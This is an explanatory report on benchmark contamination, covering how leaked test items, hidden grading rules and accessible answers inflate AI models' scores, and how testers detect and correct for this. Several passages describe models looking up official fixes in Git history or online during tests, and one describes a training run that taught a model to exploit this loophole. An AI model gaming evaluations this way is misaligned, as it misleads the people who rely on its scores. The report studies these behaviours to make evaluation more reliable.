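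Tuning becomes contamination when test items or hidden grading rules enter the training data. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades a model's work with hidden checks. While solving 63 of its tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced output containing grading rules missing from its instructions on nine tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, such rules appeared on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

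Some of these rules may be good guesses. When asked to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden checks used, but a music textbook would give similar ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a more convincing experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. K3.1 kept following the old rule.

### Answers found during the test

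A model with web access can look up the answers during a test, and this form of contamination can affect even a model that finished training before anyone wrote the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, can be found online. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, models' scores fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

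The test environment can also contain answers. According to NIST, CAISI found that models had discovered a Cybench solution that someone had accidentally included in a configuration file.

In programming tests, the project's own change history can contain the answer. Most software projects use Git, which stores each change as a "commit". A bug-fixing test gives the model the project as it stood before the fix, but if the later commits are still in the folder, the model can read the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which a model searched the history for the bug's issue number and opened the commit that fixed it.

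Several teams have measured how far scores fall when they close this loophole. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed later commits from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, restricted internet access as well.

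| Benchmark | What the testers closed off | Model | Fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Later commits | Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Later commits | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Later commits | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 |
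| SWE-Bench Pro | Git history and internet | Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Git history and internet | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, the leak helped Anthropic's closed Opus 4.7 more than the open-weight Kimi 2.6, so comparing them on the faulty version would have put Kimi three points too far behind. But the stronger model doesn't always gain more. In Cursor's test, its own Composer 2.5 started from a lower score than Opus 4.8 Max and lost more.

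Counting how often a model looks up answers would overstate how much this inflates its score. Jain found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. Those successes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model couldn't retrieve fixes. It could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved without that help.

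Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the loophole, because the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't moved. They found that it had been retrieving the official solutions from the Git history.

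The simplest remedy is to delete the repository's history and keep only the starting version, as *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* does. Testers must also deal with web access, which deleting the history does not block. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead bans two Git commands and web retrieval, and counts an otherwise successful run as a failure if the model used either command.

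That ban can punish legitimate work, because programmers often read old commits to understand the code. *FrogNano* (2026) treats reading a commit from before the starting version as harmless, and reading a later one as a leak if it mentions the same issue and changes the same files as the official fix. Testers can avoid having to make this judgement by deleting the later commits.

When testers publish transcripts of their runs, others can look for leaks the testers missed. NIST notes that SWE-bench's public logs let people check how the Git loophole had affected earlier leaderboard results.

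### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16% of the benchmark. Many had checks that rejected correct solutions or required features that the task description didn't mention. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A score well above 84% would therefore be reason to suspect that the model had seen the solutions.

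OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was added around Django 4.1.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the official fix and the checks, along with 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model labelled how much task-specific information the three models revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its prompts.

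All three models reproduced solutions or descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the description, Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identifier.

This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the material. However, OpenAI published examples rather than a leak rate for each model, and it tested no open-weight models. Its results therefore can't show whether V4 Pro or Opus 4.6 gained more from leaks, or be used to correct the five-point gap between them on this benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

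OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The company found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Searching for overlapping text

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. The tester breaks each question into n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, and looks for each one in the training data. The tester then reports either the share of a question's n-grams that appear there or the share of questions with at least one match.

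The error rates depend on *n*. Short runs cause false alarms on common phrases, while long runs can miss a copy in which a single word has changed. The method misses paraphrases and translations at any run length that avoids false alarms. It also misses contamination passed on through distillation, because the student's training data need not contain any test text.

Even an exact match doesn't always mean that a test question leaked into training. WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that has just read one can produce the other by changing a few words. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which searched the models' output rather than their training data, all four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande. Because of the paired sentences, the researchers didn't count these matches as signs of a leak.

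The bigger obstacle is that open-weight developers publish a model's parameters but usually not its training data. Outsiders therefore can't search the data for test questions and have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it trained on them.

### Token probabilities

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. In a well-known method, Min-K% Prob, the tester feeds a test question to the model and records the probability that the model gives to each token in it. The tester then takes the least likely tokens, say the lowest 20%, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities. Text that was not in the training data usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, so a high average suggests that the model was trained on the question.

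Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate these probabilities exactly. The developers of closed models reveal few or none of them, so a tester often can't run the same check on the reference model.

Min-K% Prob performs poorly, though, because simple text has few surprising tokens even if the model has never seen it. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested detection methods on 11 older open-weight models whose training data are public. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated dataset above a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Min-K% Prob scored 0.599. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean datasets, Min-K% Prob detected only 13% of the contaminated ones.

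At that threshold, an accusation would often be wrong. If 20 of 100 benchmarks had leaked, Min-K% Prob would catch about three of them and wrongly flag four of the other 80.

Newer methods compare the model's predictions with and without extra context. If a model has never seen a dataset, a few similar documents from it usually help the model predict the next one. If it has memorized the dataset, those documents help less and may even interfere. CoDeC measures the change in token probabilities and reached an AUC of 0.961, catching 70% of contaminated datasets at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lau and colleagues record only whether the context changes the model's top guess from right to wrong or the reverse. Their method had an AUC of 0.952 and caught 89%. It can work on closed models because it doesn't need the probabilities.

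These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work in a benchmark audit. All the clean datasets were newer than the models, so the methods may partly have been detecting the age of the text. The figures are also for whole datasets, and on single documents Lau and colleagues' method had an AUC of only about 0.74.

### Completing a partly shown question

Another test is to show the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with MATH-500, a popular set of 500 maths problems. The researchers gave a model the first 60% of each problem and measured how often it reproduced the remaining words exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

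Given only part of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of maths problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Skill at maths alone would not let a model complete over half of the old problems word for word but none of the new ones.

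The method needs only the model's output, but the tester must choose how much of each question to show. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the AIME 2025 problems when shown the first 60% of each, but 17% of them when shown the first 80%. The contest was held after Qwen2.5's release, so those completions must be lucky guesses, made easier because the last fifth of a maths problem is often predictable.

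Misses are a bigger concern, because a model may remember an answer but not the wording of the question, it may have learned from a paraphrase, or a developer could have trained it not to recite. When Lau and colleagues tested a similar method, it reached an AUC of only 0.73.

The Qwen findings also help explain why reinforcement learning improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while the same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that the training helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorized.

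The explanation depends on clipping, a feature of the training method that stops counting an update once a token's probability has moved too far, here by more than a fifth. If a token has a probability of 0.5, clipping acts at 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push the probability back and forth between these limits. If a memorized token has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit ever acts, so the random updates tend to raise the token's probability.

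To test the idea, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily on these only when the rewards were correct. The problems are not much like those in MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out every other explanation. But the completion results are strong evidence of contamination by themselves.

### The order of the questions

A model that has seen a benchmark file may have learned the order of the questions as well as their content. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) turns this into a statistical test. The tester joins all the questions in their published order, calculates the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text, and repeats the calculation for many shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the file should have no tendency to give the published order a higher log-probability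 than the shuffled ones.

A test with three questions has six possible orders. If the published order has a log-probability of −50 and the other five have −55, −56, −56, −57 and −58, the model assigns the published order *e*^5, or about 148, times the probability of the runner-up. But a model that was not trained on the file would still rank the published order first one time in six. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme without contamination, is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence. With five questions there are 120 orders, so ranking first would give a p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008.

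The questions in a real benchmark can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so the tester samples random orders. If four of 999 random shuffles are at least as probable under the model as the published order, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.05 flags 5% of clean benchmarks, so someone who checks 20 of them should expect one false alarm. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), an early application of the method to open-weight models with about seven billion parameters, used a stricter threshold of 0.001 and flagged every model except one on at least some multilingual benchmarks.

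The threshold doesn't limit how often the test misses contamination. A developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training, and the test will also miss questions that reached the model one at a time from different web pages. False alarms can exceed the chosen rate if the published order is a natural one, such as from easy to hard, because a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. The test also needs token probabilities, so it is easier to use on open-weight models than on closed ones.

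### How reinforcement learning hides the evidence

Most current models are trained further after pre-training, which can erase the signs that many detection methods rely on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated a Qwen2.5 model by training it on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tried to tell the questions used in training from the rest.

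Min-K% Prob and two similar methods initially had an average AUC of about 0.73. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning on other, clean questions, these methods were close to guessing. Some developers train for far more steps. The best method, LiRA, which assumes knowledge of what the training data looked like, fell from 0.89 to 0.80 after a shorter run.

Most of the contaminated model's unearned advantage remained after reinforcement learning. The model then averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, while a clean model with the same kind of training averaged 40.5%.

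Wang and colleagues traced the concealment mainly to clipping, which limits the influence of unusual correct answers. These answers are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. As training continues, the model becomes about as confident on the unseen half as on the seen half, and the difference that the detectors rely on disappears. One method's AUC fell by 14 points on a scale of 100 with clipping, compared with 2 points without it.

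A dishonest developer may not need this step. When the researchers contaminated already strong reasoning models in the final stage of training, almost every detection method was close to guessing even without this step. The models had become more confident on the questions they had seen and also on similar new ones.

Lau and colleagues found that later training left their detection signal largely intact, which seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues. But Lau's team looked for text from pre-training, and the later training they tested did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that Wang's team used.

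Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. The model may then never see a written solution, only a reward when its own answer is right, so training doesn't directly raise the probability of any particular text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods such as Min-K% Prob were no better than guessing at detecting this kind of leak.

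Their alternative, Self-Critique, checks whether the model is stuck on one way of solving a problem:

- The model answers the question, and the tester calculates its uncertainty at each token. The measure is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible next tokens.
- The tester shows the model its own answer, asks for a different solution and calculates the entropies again.
- The tester measures how similar the two series of entropies are (their cosine similarity) and multiplies the result by the length of the shorter answer divided by that of the longer. A high score suggests contamination.

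The average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another, which is too low to show that any single question was used in training. Leakage through reinforcement learning may also matter less than leakage by other routes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, short runs of reinforcement learning on test questions did not significantly change scores, although a long run might.

### Comparing scores instead of traces

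Hiding contamination doesn't help a developer if the tester looks for the inflated score itself. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect on performance and compares a model's score on the benchmark with its score on a reference test of the same skill.

The tester first runs a group of other models on both the benchmark and the reference test, then fits a curve that predicts the benchmark score from the reference score. This corrects for any difference in difficulty between the tests. The tester then subtracts the suspected model's predicted benchmark score from its actual one. If models that score 60% on the reference test usually score 65% on the benchmark, and the suspected model scores 60% on the reference test but 80% on the benchmark, the estimated inflation is 15 points. Finally, the tester resamples the questions many times to see whether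 chance could explain a difference that large.

The choice of reference test determines what the result means. If a model does worse on reworded versions of the same questions, it has memorized their wording. If it handles those but does worse on new questions of the same type, it has learned the specific questions. If it does worse only on a different benchmark for the same skill, the cause may be narrow specialization.

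ConStat needs only scores, so it works on both closed and open-weight models, and it can detect inflation from distillation. It fails if the reference test has leaked too, or if most of the comparison models are as contaminated as the model being tested. As with the permutation test, the tester chooses the false-alarm rate, while the number of misses depends on the number of questions and the size of the inflation. In 2024 it found very high contamination in the open-weight models Mistral-7B and Yi-34B, and high contamination in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

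*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It recommends that an audit record what may have leaked, what access the testers had, how they calibrated the method and checked for false positives, and how long the benchmark had been out when the model's training ended. Without these details, "no contamination found" could mean only that the testers used a weak method.

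### Correcting a contaminated score

Once testers know which items have leaked, they can estimate how much the leak affects scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this by marking every leaked item as wrong and recalculating each base model's average over the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
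| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the corrected figure is too low. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to under 4%, and a model of this quality could surely solve more than 4% of short programming tasks without having seen them. Similarly, Opus 4.8 Max could still solve most of the tasks whose answers it had been looking up. If the search found every leaked item, ERNIE's fair average is between 68.55 and 85.17, so it could be the best of the four models or the worst. Determining its rank would require testing the models on questions that none of them has seen.

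The same correction is harder to apply when the reference model is closed. Testers can run this search on an open-weight model if its developer also publishes the base version, but outsiders can't run it on Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. If testers correct only the open-weight model's score for leaked items, that model may look further behind than it is.

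## Private and newly written tests

Testers can measure how much a model's public test score is inflated by giving it new questions that are as hard as the old ones. If an open-weight model scores 80% on a public test and 72% on an equally hard new one, the public score is about 8 points too high. Suppose a closed reference model scores 85% on both tests. The open-weight model trails it by 5 points on the public test and by 13 on the new one, and 13 is the better estimate of the gap.

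### GSM1k

GSM1k, a set of school maths problems written to resemble GSM8K, was an early large-scale use of this method. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Scale AI built it. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from chatbots, wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with big numbers. The project cost about $180,000.

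Open-weight families showed the clearest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k, and the largest drops in the study reached eight points. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Comparing Phi with GPT on GSM8K alone would therefore have understated the gap between them.

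Results from a model family are more informative here than results from a single model. If a model scores about 80% on two tests of 1,200 questions each, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance could easily produce a two-point drop in one model, but not similar drops in nearly every Phi model.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops among frontier models. The models' developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of an inflated score, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a model never saw the test. It is also weak evidence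 about harder benchmarks, where even a frontier model could gain a lot from memorized answers.

A large drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k doesn't prove that the GSM8K questions leaked. Math-Shepherd, a model built on Mistral's, had one of the largest drops but gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability, which suggests that it had not memorized their text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewards passed on the reasoning needed for GSM8K. GSM1k measures how inflated a score is, whatever the cause, which is what a comparison between two models needs. Capable models can also have inflated scores. Phi-2's score dropped by six points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

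### Checking that the difficulty matches

If the new test is harder than the old one, even a clean model's score will drop. Let *d* be the number of points by which a clean model would score higher on the new test than on the old one. The inflation is then the old score minus the new score plus *d*. Testers want *d* to be close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
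- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test. On average, people solved 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- They ran two models that were too old to have seen GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found almost no difference between the tests. Both models were poor at maths, so this check could have missed a modest difference in difficulty.

GSM1k may thus be slightly easier than GSM8K. If so, the drops are slightly smaller than the inflation. An error in *d* matters less when testers compare two models, because it shifts both models' drops by about the same amount.

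A model can be wrongly accused of contamination if no one checks whether the private questions are harder than the public ones. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-2 and its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, says the published ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easier than the unpublished ones, and it treats a difference of up to ten points between the two sets as normal. The Decoder reports that many models do much worse on the unpublished puzzles and names contamination as the likely reason, but some of that drop comes from the difference in difficulty.

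ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 members of the public. It kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts, and it balanced the difficulty of the sets. According to its *ARC-AGI-2* page, a model that hasn't overfitted to the published puzzles should get the same score on each set, to within one point.

A simpler way to match difficulty is to write all the questions together and then randomly choose which to keep secret. Search Engine Journal quotes Epoch AI's Glazer describing this plan for the secret part of FrontierMath. Random choice makes the two parts equally hard on average, but with only a few dozen questions, one part can still be noticeably easier by chance.

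### Tests refreshed by date

Testers can avoid writing new questions by using ones that are published regularly, such as those from annual maths contests. They choose questions published after all the models in the comparison had finished training, and block web access during the test.

This method suits open-weight models especially well because downloaded parameters don't change. A tester who saves a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro today can run it on next year's contests and be sure the questions weren't in its training data. The developer of a closed model may update it without changing its name, so the tester has to rely on what the developer says about when it was trained.

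A recent contest does not protect against contamination if the model is newer still. CAISI ran V4 Pro in April 2026 on maths contests from 2024 and 2025, whose questions could already have entered its training data. Difficulty also varies from year to year. A year in which contestants did unusually badly probably had a harder paper. Testers can also compare two contests by running models older than both and seeing whether their scores change. Either way, they need several contests, because a model that solves 80% of such problems has a standard error of about ten percentage points on a 15-question paper.

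Older published work may also contain all or part of the answer to a newly written question. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

Testers can also write a question as a template and fill in new numbers for every run. Zhang and colleagues point out that these versions cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, because they all need the same reasoning.

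### The lag on private and public tests

Public tests seem to make open-weight models look much closer to the frontier than private tests do. Ihle (2026) analysed 17 benchmarks in May 2026 and found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

For most of the benchmarks, the analysis sets a threshold at every five percentage points and records when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to cross some of the same ones, giving a lag of 4.3 months for each. The eight private and nine public benchmarks supplied about 110 lags. The analysis then fits a smooth trend to the lags in each group, dating each lag by the open-weight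 model's release.

Few benchmarks include every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. The researchers sometimes overruled it, always to keep a measurement it had rejected. The 110 measurements also provide less information than 110 independent ones would, because one strong release can cross thresholds on many benchmarks at once.

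*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The figures are now half a year old, but the difference between private and public tests matters more here than the exact lag on either.

### Whether contamination explains the difference

Ihle attributes the difference to developers of open-weight models, who may leave test questions in their training data or tune their models to public tests. The GSM1k results make this plausible, since open-weight families showed the clearest drops.

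The size of the difference is harder to explain by inflated scores on public tests. If closed models gain two points a month, inflation of eight points, the largest drop on GSM1k, would account for four extra months of lag. If they gain five points a month, it would take 20 points of inflation to account for the same four months, far more than Zhang and colleagues found in any model. Closed models have also seen public tests, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed, and their own inflation would cancel out part of the effect.

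The private and public tests also cover different subjects. The private group includes the two ARC-AGI puzzle sets, FrontierMath and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The public group includes GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. All three benchmarks that the analysis classes as "reasoning" are private, so if open-weight models are worse at abstract puzzles, they will look worse on private tests even without any leaks. A test can also produce a wide gap without being secret, as V4 Pro's deficit on CAISI's hacking challenges showed.

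The way testers run open-weight models may add to the models' lag behind the frontier on private tests. To keep the questions from the developer, testers often use a copy hosted by another provider, and the model scores lower if that provider runs it badly. On several public benchmarks, by contrast, many of the scores come from developers, who can choose favourable settings.

Matched sets could separate these explanations. Suppose V4 Pro scored ten points lower on the unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than on the published ones, while Opus 4.6 scored the same on both. Since both sets cover the same subject at the same difficulty, the likely cause would be contamination or tuning. If neither model scored lower on the unpublished puzzles, V4 Pro's lower score than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 would reflect a real difference in ability or a fault in how the testers ran the model. Without such comparisons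 in several subjects, it is safer to treat the four months as the combined effect of contamination, subject and test conditions.

### Who receives the questions

An evaluator with enough hardware can keep the questions private by running an open-weight model on its own machines. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer or a licensed host. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked.

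Sending a private test's questions to a developer can help its next model, but not the one being tested, which has already finished training. The developer doesn't need the official answers, since its staff or models may be able to work them out. The first comparison on a new private test is therefore fair to both sides, but later ones may favour closed models.

Contracts offer some protection. ARC Prize requires every company that receives its unpublished puzzles to agree not to keep them. But in June 2026, Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize refused to run its official tests on those terms. Its *Results* page now lists a score of 89.2% for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-2, so it did eventually test the model.

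### ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set

ARC Prize divides its unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles into two sets of 120. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set and reserves the fully private set for a competition in which no outside company receives the puzzles. A leak from the commercial tests would therefore not compromise the competition.

ARC Prize admits that its semi-private puzzles may leak over time. It watches for this by comparing scores on the published and semi-private sets. If models once did better on the published puzzles and that gap shrinks, the semi-private ones may have started to leak. But the gap also shrinks when models become good enough to solve nearly everything, so ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

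Developers of open-weight models may also benefit from this exposure, because ARC Prize doesn't promise to run their models on its own machines. Its policy is to use another provider when a model's developer offers no service of its own. DeepSeek offers one, so it may have received the puzzles too.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI could not disclose the funding until the day OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the test, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI apologised.

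Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When GPT-5.4 was tested, OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had the text and solutions for 28 of the 48 harder problems in Tier 4.

If OpenAI had trained its models on the FrontierMath solutions, the models should do better on the problems that OpenAI can see in full than on the others. Epoch AI's tests allow this comparison. The Tier 4 figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

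| Problems | Model | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 25% | 55% |
| Tier 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 18% | 50% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But inflation of ten points could easily go unnoticed in Tiers 1 to 3, where only 53 solutions were withheld and the standard error of the difference is between seven and eight points. The withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which would hide a leak.

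Epoch AI has a verbal agreement that OpenAI will not train on the FrontierMath problems, according to a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. As described there, the agreement doesn't mention using the problems to choose between versions of a model, which can also raise a score. Developers of open-weight models have no comparable access. Any benefit OpenAI gets from its access would make closed models cross FrontierMath thresholds earlier and so exaggerate how far open-weight models lag, although there is no clear sign of this in the scores.

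### How a private test loses its value

Even a secret test can become a poor guide to ability if developers train for its format. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, up from a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 was statistically tied with the open-weight Kimi K3 on Witness, but led it by 90.4% to 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

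Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that it doesn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, since the weak results on Witness came partly from one unusual game. Both may be right, because practice on one kind of puzzle can improve a model's reasoning on related ones. But whether the open-weight Kimi K3 looks level or far behind depends on which of the two private puzzle tests is used.

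Private tests also saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that keeping questions private did little to delay saturation. The finding is tentative because only four of the 60 were private, but ARC Prize's scores are consistent with it. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 93% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

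A private or newly written test can show how far an open-weight model is behind the frontier. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How outsiders can check a private test

Secrecy also hides faulty questions, as the FrontierMath audit showed. Publishing a few examples helps readers see what the test is like. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems are public, and readers can read logs of models attempting public problems. But 12 problems are too few to show how many of the secret ones are faulty.

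An independent auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and check a random sample of the questions. If 10% of the questions were faulty, a sample of 30 would contain no faults only about 4% of the time, so a clean sample would be good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The auditor should draw the sample, because an evaluator could otherwise choose its best questions. ARC Prize has a panel of three outside academics, but they review its methods and policy rather than each result.

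Scale AI delayed publishing GSM1k, but promised to release all the problems in June 2025, or earlier if three open-weight models from different lineages reached 95%. By then the test would be too easy to be worth protecting, and other researchers could check the questions and the earlier scores.

Delayed publication works better if the evaluator can prove that it hasn't changed the test. Before running any model, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character. Once the file is public, anyone can recalculate the code and see whether it matches. The evaluator could use the same method to commit to its scoring rules and list of models in advance.

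## Running the downloaded model correctly

Testers who run an open-weight model badly can make it look further behind the frontier than it is. Closed models rarely have this problem, because the developer or a licensed host runs them. The tester or a third-party provider chooses an open-weight model's hardware, settings and serving software (the program that loads the parameters and generates text), so the same parameters can produce quite different scores.

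### Faults and their signs

Testers and providers often save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, 1,000 GB at eight bits and 500 GB at four. The rounding errors can change which words the model produces. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with four-bit parameters and released it in that form, according to the *Kimi K3* model card, so low precision isn't a fault in itself. The risk comes from compressing a model further than its developer did. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized files in public collections that don't work at all.

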